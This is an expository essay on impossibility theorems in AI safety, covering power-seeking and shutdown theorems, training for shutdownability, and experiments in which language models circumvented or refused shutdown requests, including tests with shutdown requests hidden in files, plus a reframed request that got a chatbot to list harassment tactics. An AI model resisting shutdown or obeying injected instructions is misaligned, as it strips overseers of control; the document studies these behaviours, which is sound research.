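| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

The general proof uses the symmetry between the options. Swapping the rewards for "off" and "window" turns any reward function that favours switching off into one that favours staying on. Different starting functions give different results, so at least as many functions favour staying on as favour switching off. Swapping "off" with "door" gives a second set of functions that favour staying on. With 1,000 places to stay, switching off would be best in only one of every 1,001 arrangements of the rewards. In Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck in one final state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few of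 them resemble the game's scoring.

Turner and colleagues define *power* as the best reward the agent can achieve from a given position, averaged over possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of ½. Being in the room has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Entering the room therefore counts as seeking power.

"Most" here refers to the possible ways of rearranging any given reward function's rewards among the states, with each rearrangement given equal weight. The theorem doesn't establish how likely developers are to choose a particular rearrangement, or how likely training is to produce it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. A designer can easily write down a reward that favors shutdown, such as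 1 for being off and 0 for everything else.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power disempowers others.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this gap is too large for the theorem to support fears of a catastrophe. In the theorem's sense, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

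Thorstad also questions the method of counting. Suppose developers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can easily avoid the danger this way, or a sensible agent would value every state in Dreamland about the same as being off. The second answer is more plausible, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The result of the measure-zero argument about safe policies also depended on how one counted.

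### From optimal agents to trained ones

A policy trained on a reward may not be optimal for it. Turner and colleagues pointed out that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expected their main conclusions to generalise. Turner later became more critical of the result and called its focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies by replacing optimality with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing the target of a decision process changes what it chooses. Suppose an agent goes to the place with the highest reward only 60% of the time and otherwise picks a place at random. Its policy isn't optimal, but swapping the rewards for "off" and "window" still swaps how often it chooses them, so the symmetry argument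 still works. Switching off is the agent's most likely choice in only two of the six arrangements above, and in the other four it is more likely to stay on than to switch off.

This applies much better to trained systems, because developers can often redirect training by changing the reward. But it doesn't show that the targets developers choose are typical of all possible targets. Similarly, the fact that most possible recipes are inedible is no reason to expect an inedible dinner from a chef who could follow almost any recipe.

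In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar apply the idea to an agent that meets a new situation after training. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function that fits its training, and that all such functions are equally likely. In the new situation, the agent can shut down or go to states it never saw in training, including a "recurring" state to which it can keep returning. If shutting down is best under its reward function, the "off" state must have a higher reward than the recurring state. Swapping those two rewards gives a function that fits the training equally well, since neither state occurred in training. Under the new function, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards does better to keep returning to the recurring state than to shut down. When there are many recurring states, avoiding shutdown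 is best under most of the functions that fit the training.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. This resembles the assumption behind Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, under which training on some cases gives no information about others. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. This is a good objection to the equal weighting, but it doesn't show that models will generalise well to shutdown, for which their training may have included few relevant examples.

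### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Some theorems avoid counting reward functions by starting with an agent's preferences. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley's First Theorem assumes six conditions:

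- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would do next after each action, and uses these predictions to decide what to do now.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it does not care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, as long as everything else is the same.
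- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind shifting probability from one to the other.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

An agent that meets these conditions and prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone, and a 10% chance if the agent interferes. By the third condition, interfering does not in itself make the outcome worse for the agent, and the theorem assumes that interfering changes only these chances. Better Chances then implies that the agent interferes. By the same reasoning,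 an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed.

An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this problem. The Second Theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and a further condition, *Completeness*, which requires that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

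Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short run or a long run and discover between zero and five facts in either. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. The proof then goes:

1. Suppose the agent has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three facts. By Completeness, it is indifferent between them.
2. It prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three.
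3. By Transitivity, it also prefers the long run with four facts to the short run with three.
4. By the same reasoning, it prefers the short run with three facts to any long run with fewer than three.

Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. The agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, and in each of those pairs it has a reason to influence the button.

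The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will also accept a loss to delay shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and has no preference between shutting down and running for one more step without discovering anything. It will then give up the 50 facts to delay shutdown and discover the 101.

Thornley uses the theorems as a guide to design, since an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. They do not show that a safe and useful agent is impossible. One obvious choice is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because an agent could interfere in many ways, including deception, threats and the use of other agents. Nobody could be confident that the trained aversion covered all of them or was strong enough to outweigh a very attractive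 opportunity. This concern is reasonable, but it rests on the limits of current training and inspection methods, not on the theorems.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that the theorems ignore how a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when asked. A request to shut down can also give an agent evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes may therefore prefer to shut down when asked, even if it has no special aversion to touching the shutdown button.

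The reply assumes that the agent cares about people's wishes and believes that people know what they are doing. If the agent has to learn those wishes from behaviour, it also needs the right assumptions about human error. Thorstad argues that the failure would have to be severe to cause a catastrophe, since an imperfectly aligned agent can still respond to an emphatic warning. Thornley's approach is meant for cases where developers can't be sure that the agent would respond even to such a warning.

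### Dropping Completeness

Thornley proposes training agents that violate Completeness. They would have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is the full sequence of events until shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length. It would have no preference between runs of different lengths, and would choose between them at random.

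This differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will prefer whichever one offers an extra dollar. A POST agent that has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three facts still has no preference if the long run offers four, so Step 1 of the proof fails. POST, together with other conditions, also implies that the agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different run lengths.

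*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a separate case for incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which the AI system's payoff depends on how well it satisfies human preferences.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested a training method for POST in small grid worlds where agents collect coins. The agent plays the same grid many times. The reward for each coin shrinks the more often the agent has already chosen a run of the same length as the current one. The agent therefore does best by choosing run lengths at random and collecting as many coins as it can in each run.

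*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural-network agents and to two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The language models chose among descriptions of four runs, the best and worst short runs and the best and worst long runs. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50%, and the models almost never chose the worst run of either length.

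A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to avoid shutdown. Suppose a short run scores 10, a long run scores 30, and each is equally likely, so the average is 20. Interfering with shutdown lowers the scores to 9 and 28 but raises the chance of a long run to 90%, so the average becomes 26.1. A model that maximises its expected score would interfere, but one that has learned not to give up score for a longer run would not, because interfering lowers the score for both lengths. On 500 such questions, the training lowered the average probability of interfering from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

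These results show that models can be trained, to some extent, to have the preferences Thornley describes, and that these preferences partly carry over to a new kind of choice. A 30% chance of interfering is still far from the theory, in which the agent never interferes. Llama also overgeneralized and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score for both lengths. The models were small and chose from written options, so the tests do not show how a capable agent would behave with real control over its own shutdown.

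Thorstad raises the different objection that POST makes agents less useful. In one grid, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, which leaves time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses it every time, while a POST agent presses it only half the time, however many extra coins the longer run offers. Cullen and colleagues reported that their agents were at least as useful as ordinary ones, but they measured usefulness relative to the length of run the agent had chosen. They acknowledge that the total number of coins would better match the everyday meaning of "usefulness".

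POST also does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents that resist shutdown. One of the researchers accepts this in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, an online version of the 2026 paper, but argues that exact copies would share the original's lack of preference and that the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. Agents that approve successors by proof face a related problem, though theirs comes from the limits of proof rather than the successor's preferences.

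### How trained models respond to shutdown requests

The prediction that trained models will avoid shutdown is one of the easier ones to test. Thorstad describes an experiment from 2026 in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. This suggests the models were mostly trying to finish the task and had received unclear or conflicting instructions.

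Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a wider range of tasks and settings in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into records of software tasks and observed what seven models did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with software developers.

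The researchers also ran tests without signatures. In some of these, they hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its work, where the right response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
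| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that met the conditions of Thornley's First Theorem and preferred to keep running would try to prevent shutdown every time it could. These models usually stopped, but how often they did depended heavily on the task, the wording and whether they could confirm who was asking. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason they gave for continuing was that the request looked suspicious. This supports Thorstad's point that the request itself matters.

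Some of the failures fit the theory better. In the developer conversations, 61% of the refusals and other failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished, the kind of reason one would expect from the power-seeking theorems. Biyani and colleagues caution that these explanations may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

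The experiment also differed slightly from the theorem because it measured whether a model obeys a request to stop. Thornley's agent always shuts down once someone presses the button, and can only influence whether the button is pressed. A model could obey every request to stop and still act earlier to make such requests less likely.

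## Criteria for applying a theorem to a trained system

When an argument from a theorem to a real AI system fails, the proof is usually correct and the flaw is in the bridge premise, which links the two. Eight questions drawn from the arguments about containment, hallucination, fairness, preferences and shutdown can help test that premise.

### Eight questions

1. Does the theorem cover this system, or only the class of all programs? Rice's theorem covers the class, so it does not make any particular trained network unverifiable. The base-rate identity covers every imperfect yes-or-no predictor, including COMPAS.
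2. Are "every" and "there is" in the order that the claim needs? The diagonal proof about hallucination shows that for every model there is a world in which it fails. The claim needs every model to fail in our world.
3. Does the formal term match the concern? In the theorem about containing a superintelligence, a sealed box that blocks every action does not count as containment.
4. Does the theorem forbid only perfection, or low error rates too? Risk scores cannot meet the conflicting fairness criteria exactly, but they may come within a few percentage points when base rates are similar.
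5. Does the worst case arise in use, or can an adversary choose it? The networks in the proof that verification is NP-hard encode logic puzzles, which developers have no reason to deploy. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot, however, searches for its worst inputs.
6. Does the result depend on unproved assumptions or very large sizes? Most of the hardness results need P ≠ NP, and verifiers still solved networks that encoded formulas with up to 100 variables.
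7. Must we keep every condition? Arrow's theorem needs independence of irrelevant alternatives, which many social choice theorists would weaken, and Thornley proposes to drop Completeness.
8. Would the same argument rule out something that exists? The argument that nobody can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data would also rule out networks that label photographs.

The quickest question to answer is often whether something that already exists is a counterexample. The blog post *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) applies this question to the halting problem. Many real programs are easy to check, such as those that repeat steps only a fixed number of times, and a Microsoft project called TERMINATOR had good success detecting whether programs could hang. Anyone who thinks Turing's theorem rules out such tools must have misread it. But a counterexample shows only that an argument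 contains a mistake, and the other questions help find it.

A mismatch between a formal term and the real concern is easy to miss when the term is also an everyday word. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an example. Torkel Franzén, a logician who wrote a book on its use and abuse, thinks no other mathematical theorem has interested non-mathematicians as much. In everyday use, "incomplete" suggests a general gap in knowledge, but in the theorem it means that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove some sentence of arithmetic. A theory of another subject could still be complete if its statements could not be read as statements about whole numbers.

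### When a critic owes an explanation

People can also use these questions as an excuse to ignore inconvenient theorems. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) lists common complaints about hardness results, including that they concern only the worst case and that they describe what happens as problems grow without limit.

The complaint about size is partly justified. Theorists usually call a method efficient if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size *n*. This definition includes a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which would never finish in practice even when *n* is 2. It also excludes a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, although that method needs only about 22,000 steps when *n* is a billion. Aaronson replies that such cases are rare and that the theoretical distinction has matched practical experience remarkably often.

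He also notes that researchers now study how hard problems are on average, largely because cryptography depends on it. For a few problems, random inputs are provably as hard as the hardest ones. So a critic who objects that a theorem concerns only the worst case should also have some reason to think that the cases that arise in practice are easier.

Aaronson thinks that anyone who rejects the conclusion of the best available theory has to explain why. An engineer who expects to verify large ReLU networks despite the hardness theorem might believe that P = NP, that trained networks are easier than the worst case, or that a verifier that sometimes gives no answer is good enough. These beliefs have different consequences, and the verification competition provides evidence about the second.

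Pointing out that a real system is finite seldom fully answers an impossibility theorem. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Aaronson recounts, Gödel asked instead about proofs of at most *n* symbols. A program can settle that question by trying every string up to that length, but with *n* = 1,000 there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Gödel wanted to know whether a much faster method exists, which is essentially the question of whether P = NP. Limiting the length makes the problem solvable in principle, but solving it may still take too much computation in practice.

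### Four conclusions that a theorem can support

Brcic and Yampolskiy, who sorted impossibility results by mechanism, found that some were too specific or had implicit assumptions that limited their use. To judge a claim about safety, it is more helpful to sort theorems by what they allow one to conclude. Each kind of conclusion needs a further premise before it becomes "this cannot be done":

| What the theorem supports | Example | Further premise needed |
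|---|---|---|
| No universal method exists | Rice's theorem | Only a universal method would be good enough |
| Some requirement must give way | The base-rate identity | People cannot relax any of the requirements, even slightly |
| The error rate has a lower bound | The bound for calibrated language models | The system must meet the theorem's conditions, and the bound is higher than people can accept |
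| The data do not settle the question without an extra assumption | Inferring preferences from behaviour | No suitable assumption is available |

The further premises are rarely mathematical. For instance, a 5% error rate may be acceptable in a system that recommends films but not in one that recommends doses of medicine.

Physicists have had similar trouble with impossibility results, which they call no-go theorems. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, describes such a theorem as a contradiction between a goal and a set of assumptions. Some assumptions are about nature, and others are about the mathematics used to represent it. The theorem shows that the goal and the assumptions cannot all hold, but not which to give up. Researchers often give up the goal, because nobody has achieved it yet.

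In the 1960s, physicists hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate different kinds of particle to one another. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the two could be combined only in a trivial way, and much of the work stopped. A few years later, three groups with other motives found a non-trivial combination, now called supersymmetry. The theorem had assumed that symmetries form a structure called a Lie algebra, though Coleman and Mandula had not included this among the five conditions they listed. The three groups used a more general structure that mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s.

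An older case, von Neumann's 1932 proof that "hidden variables" could not complete quantum mechanics, is harder to judge. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had assumed what he set out to prove, but many physicists accepted the result for decades. Theories of the kind he supposedly excluded do exist. The physicist John Bell later called the proof "foolish", but the philosopher Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misread von Neumann's claim.

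Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first "best understood as go theorems", because they show which assumptions researchers could try changing. If every alternative turns out badly, the case for impossibility strengthens. This advice suits AI safety well because engineers choose many of a system's properties, which physicists cannot do with the laws of nature.

How much an impossibility result matters also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that Bell's inequalities are no-go theorems only when combined with further premises. They may matter a great deal in a debate about the nature of reality but not at all in a discussion of what engineers can build to reproduce the same statistics.

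### Agreement between unreliable machines

Computer science has a good precedent for treating an impossibility theorem as a guide to design. Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree on whether to accept a transfer. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no procedure can guarantee a decision if even one computer might stop without warning.

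The theorem assumes that messages always arrive but may take any length of time. The computers have no synchronised clocks and make no random choices, so none of them can tell whether another has stopped or is merely slow. Call a situation *open* if both decisions are still possible. The proof then has three steps:

1. Some starting situation is open. Otherwise there would be two starting situations that differ only in one computer's initial vote and lead to opposite decisions. If that computer stopped at once, the others could not tell the two situations apart, so they would make the same decision in both.
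2. From any open situation, any waiting message can be delivered, perhaps after some others, so that the situation stays open. Otherwise the decision would depend on a single step by one computer. If that computer stopped, the others could not know which way the step had gone.
3. Repeating the second step forever delivers every message without ever producing a decision.

Fischer and colleagues warned against concluding from their theorem that reliable distributed databases are impossible. They wrote that it shows the need for more realistic assumptions about timing and "less stringent requirements on the solution". They also described a procedure that works if more than half of the computers are running at the start and none stops later.

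Michael Ben-Or had already shown in 1983 that random choices are one way to resolve a deadlock. If deadlocked computers toss coins, an endless run remains possible but has probability zero.

Two widely used protocols, Paxos and Raft, guarantee that computers never make conflicting decisions, but not that they reach a decision under every possible timing. A leader proposes a value, which becomes final once a majority accepts it. Any two majorities share at least one computer, and this overlap, together with rules about what a new leader may propose, prevents conflicting decisions. If the leader is silent for too long, the others choose a new one. The old leader may only be slow, in which case replacing it causes a delay but does not corrupt the records.

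With unlucky enough timing, the computers could keep replacing leaders forever, as the theorem implies. Raft makes this unlikely by having each computer wait for a random time before it tries to become leader. Kubernetes, which manages software in many data centres, keeps its records in a database that uses Raft.

A sound but incomplete verifier makes a similar compromise. But engineers could prove that their protocols worked because they had a precise requirement, that no two computers decide differently. The claim "this AI system is safe" would have to be made similarly precise before anyone could prove it.

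### Whether feature scores reveal what a model would do

People often want to know how a model's output would change if one input changed. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether saving more would help, and a hospital may ask whether a model that reads X-rays is responding to a watermark. *Feature attribution* methods score each input's contribution to the output, and many people use the scores to answer such questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that some of the most common methods cannot guarantee better answers than guessing.

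The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the model's output for the example being explained minus its average output on a baseline set of comparison examples. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

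With a single feature, completeness fixes the score. Suppose three models estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, based only on savings. The applicant has $10,000, and the baseline is a person with no savings:

| | No savings | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | Score for savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 55% | 60% | 65% | +40 |
| Model B | 20% | 65% | 60% | 55% | +40 |
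| Model C | 80% | 55% | 60% | 65% | −20 |

Models A and B give savings the same score, but saving another $1,000 would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant, yet their scores have opposite signs. The general proof likewise takes any behaviour near the example and adds behaviour far away that produces any chosen score. It extends to many features by using a model that ignores all but one of them, so the ignored features score zero and the remaining feature gets the whole difference.

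Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a rule that uses the scores to pick one of two answers, such as "saving more helps" or "saving more hurts". For each answer, the rule has a lowest chance of being right among the models for which that answer is true. These two lowest chances add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin toss also reaches.

For every rule there are models on which it does no better than guessing, but the network that a particular bank uses may not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the rules' scores with what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as measuring how the output responds to a tiny change, sometimes did much better on the tables but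 were no better than guessing on images.

Another result concerns averages. For a simple family of curves, the score's sign gives the wrong direction for between 25% and 50% of the models. Failure is therefore not confined to a few contrived cases, and the argument does well on most of the eight questions:

| Question | Answer for feature attribution |
|---|---|
| Does the theorem cover the system? | Yes, if the model comes from a class that includes simple piecewise-linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do |
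| Is the quantifier order right? | Not for a claim about one network, so that claim depends on experiments |
| Does the formal term match? | Yes for "what if this input changed?", but the scores do correctly divide up the difference from the baseline |
| Does it forbid only perfection? | No, it denies any guarantee better than guessing |
| Does the worst case matter? | Yes, because ordinary networks show similar failures and a company could design a model to produce reassuring scores |
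| Are there unproved assumptions or huge sizes? | No, one feature is enough |
| Must we keep every condition? | No, users can give up completeness |
| Would it rule out something that exists? | No, the scores work for purely linear models, but the theorem requires a richer class |

The theorem is a good reason to distrust some current practices. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival, but a score of zero doesn't establish that.

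Despite the theorem, people can still find out how a network behaves by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Each test at a random point in the range then has at least a 20% chance of detecting the difference, so 11 tests detect it with a probability above 90%. For ten features that vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 tests are enough. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits narrow questions.

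Scoring groups of features instead of individual features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions in which one group of features is correlated, but gives a positive result for methods that score groups.

### Advice that reaches both attacker and defender

A newer theorem concerns a common difficulty with chatbots, which is that malicious users can get help by posing as honest ones. When a user asked how to make a coworker unhappy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help. When the user instead claimed to suspect that a coworker was planning to do this to them, the model listed likely tactics with examples. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether a capable enough AI could always find advice that helps the honest user without helping the malicious one.

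The model is a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a guard can watch one of two vaults each night, and a burglar can try one. Vault A holds $3,000 and vault B holds $1,000. The guard's best strategy is to watch A on three nights out of four, chosen at random. The burglar then averages $750 a night whichever vault he tries, since A is unguarded a quarter of the time and B three-quarters of the time. The burglar's best strategy is to try A on a quarter of nights, also chosen at random, which yields an average of $750 whichever vault the guard watches.

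Anyone can work this out with two vaults, but it becomes harder with thousands of options. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the players can solve systems of linear equations but may be unable to find their best strategies without help. They prove that in almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can calculate the attacker's by solving linear equations. Three conditions are therefore incompatible:

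- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the AI's advice is enough for the defender to find the best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to do so.
- **No situational awareness:** both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The assumption about what the players can compute is doubtful. Standard methods solve these games in polynomial time, as Aaronson also notes, so an attacker with ordinary software may not need any advice. The limit on the players makes sense only if some problems solvable in polynomial time do not reduce to calculating determinants. Computer scientists believe this, but it is a further unproved assumption.

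Mattsson and colleagues also give a version in which the unaided problem is hard if P ≠ NP. The defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and both sides' best strategies depend on whether an exactly equal split exists. Good advice to the defender reveals the answer to the attacker. But a well-known method finds equal splits quickly unless the numbers are enormous, so this version also has little relevance to games of ordinary size.

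A bigger problem is the definition of harm, which counts advice as maximally harmful if the attacker can always use it to find the best strategy. In the example, a burglar who reads the guard's advice still expects $750 and cannot raise that average while the guard follows the advice. In larger games, public advice can help an attacker avoid mistakes, so the defender would prefer to receive it privately. Even when the advice is public, a defender who follows it does at least as well as the best result any strategy can guarantee. The advice could do more damage to people who never see it or cannot act on it, but the model does not include them.

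The theorem also does not rule out a compromise, because it requires the AI to help the defender fully in every game. An AI that withholds its most dangerous advice is compatible with the other two conditions if the attacker needs that advice. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that this model does not show how much less helpful the AI would have to be.

In the second model, the AI has information that the players lack, and some effects of sharing it can be calculated. In one game, two players look for a treasure in one of two places and split it if they choose the same place. Telling only the defender where it is raises the defender's expected share from a half to three-quarters, but telling both leaves it at a half. Another game has four equally likely situations. Only the defender can exploit knowledge of the first two, and only the attacker can exploit knowledge of the other two. If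 the AI publicly identifies the situation when it is one of the first two, and otherwise says only that it is one of the other two, the defender's expected payoff rises from a half to three-quarters. Public advice can therefore sometimes help only the defender. Ordinary safety tips, such as keeping notes on a hostile coworker's behaviour, seem to work this way.

An AI can also reveal information by staying silent. Suppose an AI truthfully announces when a defender is strong, which deters attacks. Attackers will then infer that any defender it says nothing about is weak. Mattsson and colleagues construct an example in which the two sides' interests are not completely opposed and this lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. The defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

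The theorem does fit chatbots well in one respect. Its worst case is realistic, because attackers choose their own requests and can copy an honest user's words exactly. If a chatbot's only information about its users is what they type, it has to give the attacker and the honest user the same answer.

The third condition is therefore the natural one to relax. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, asking follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker, or encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. AI companies already restrict early access to some of their most capable models to approved organisations. An attacker may still invent a convincing story or behave well for months to gain access. The theorem does not measure what the AI can verify or how hard it is for an attacker to pass as a defender, and how well vetting works depends on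 both.
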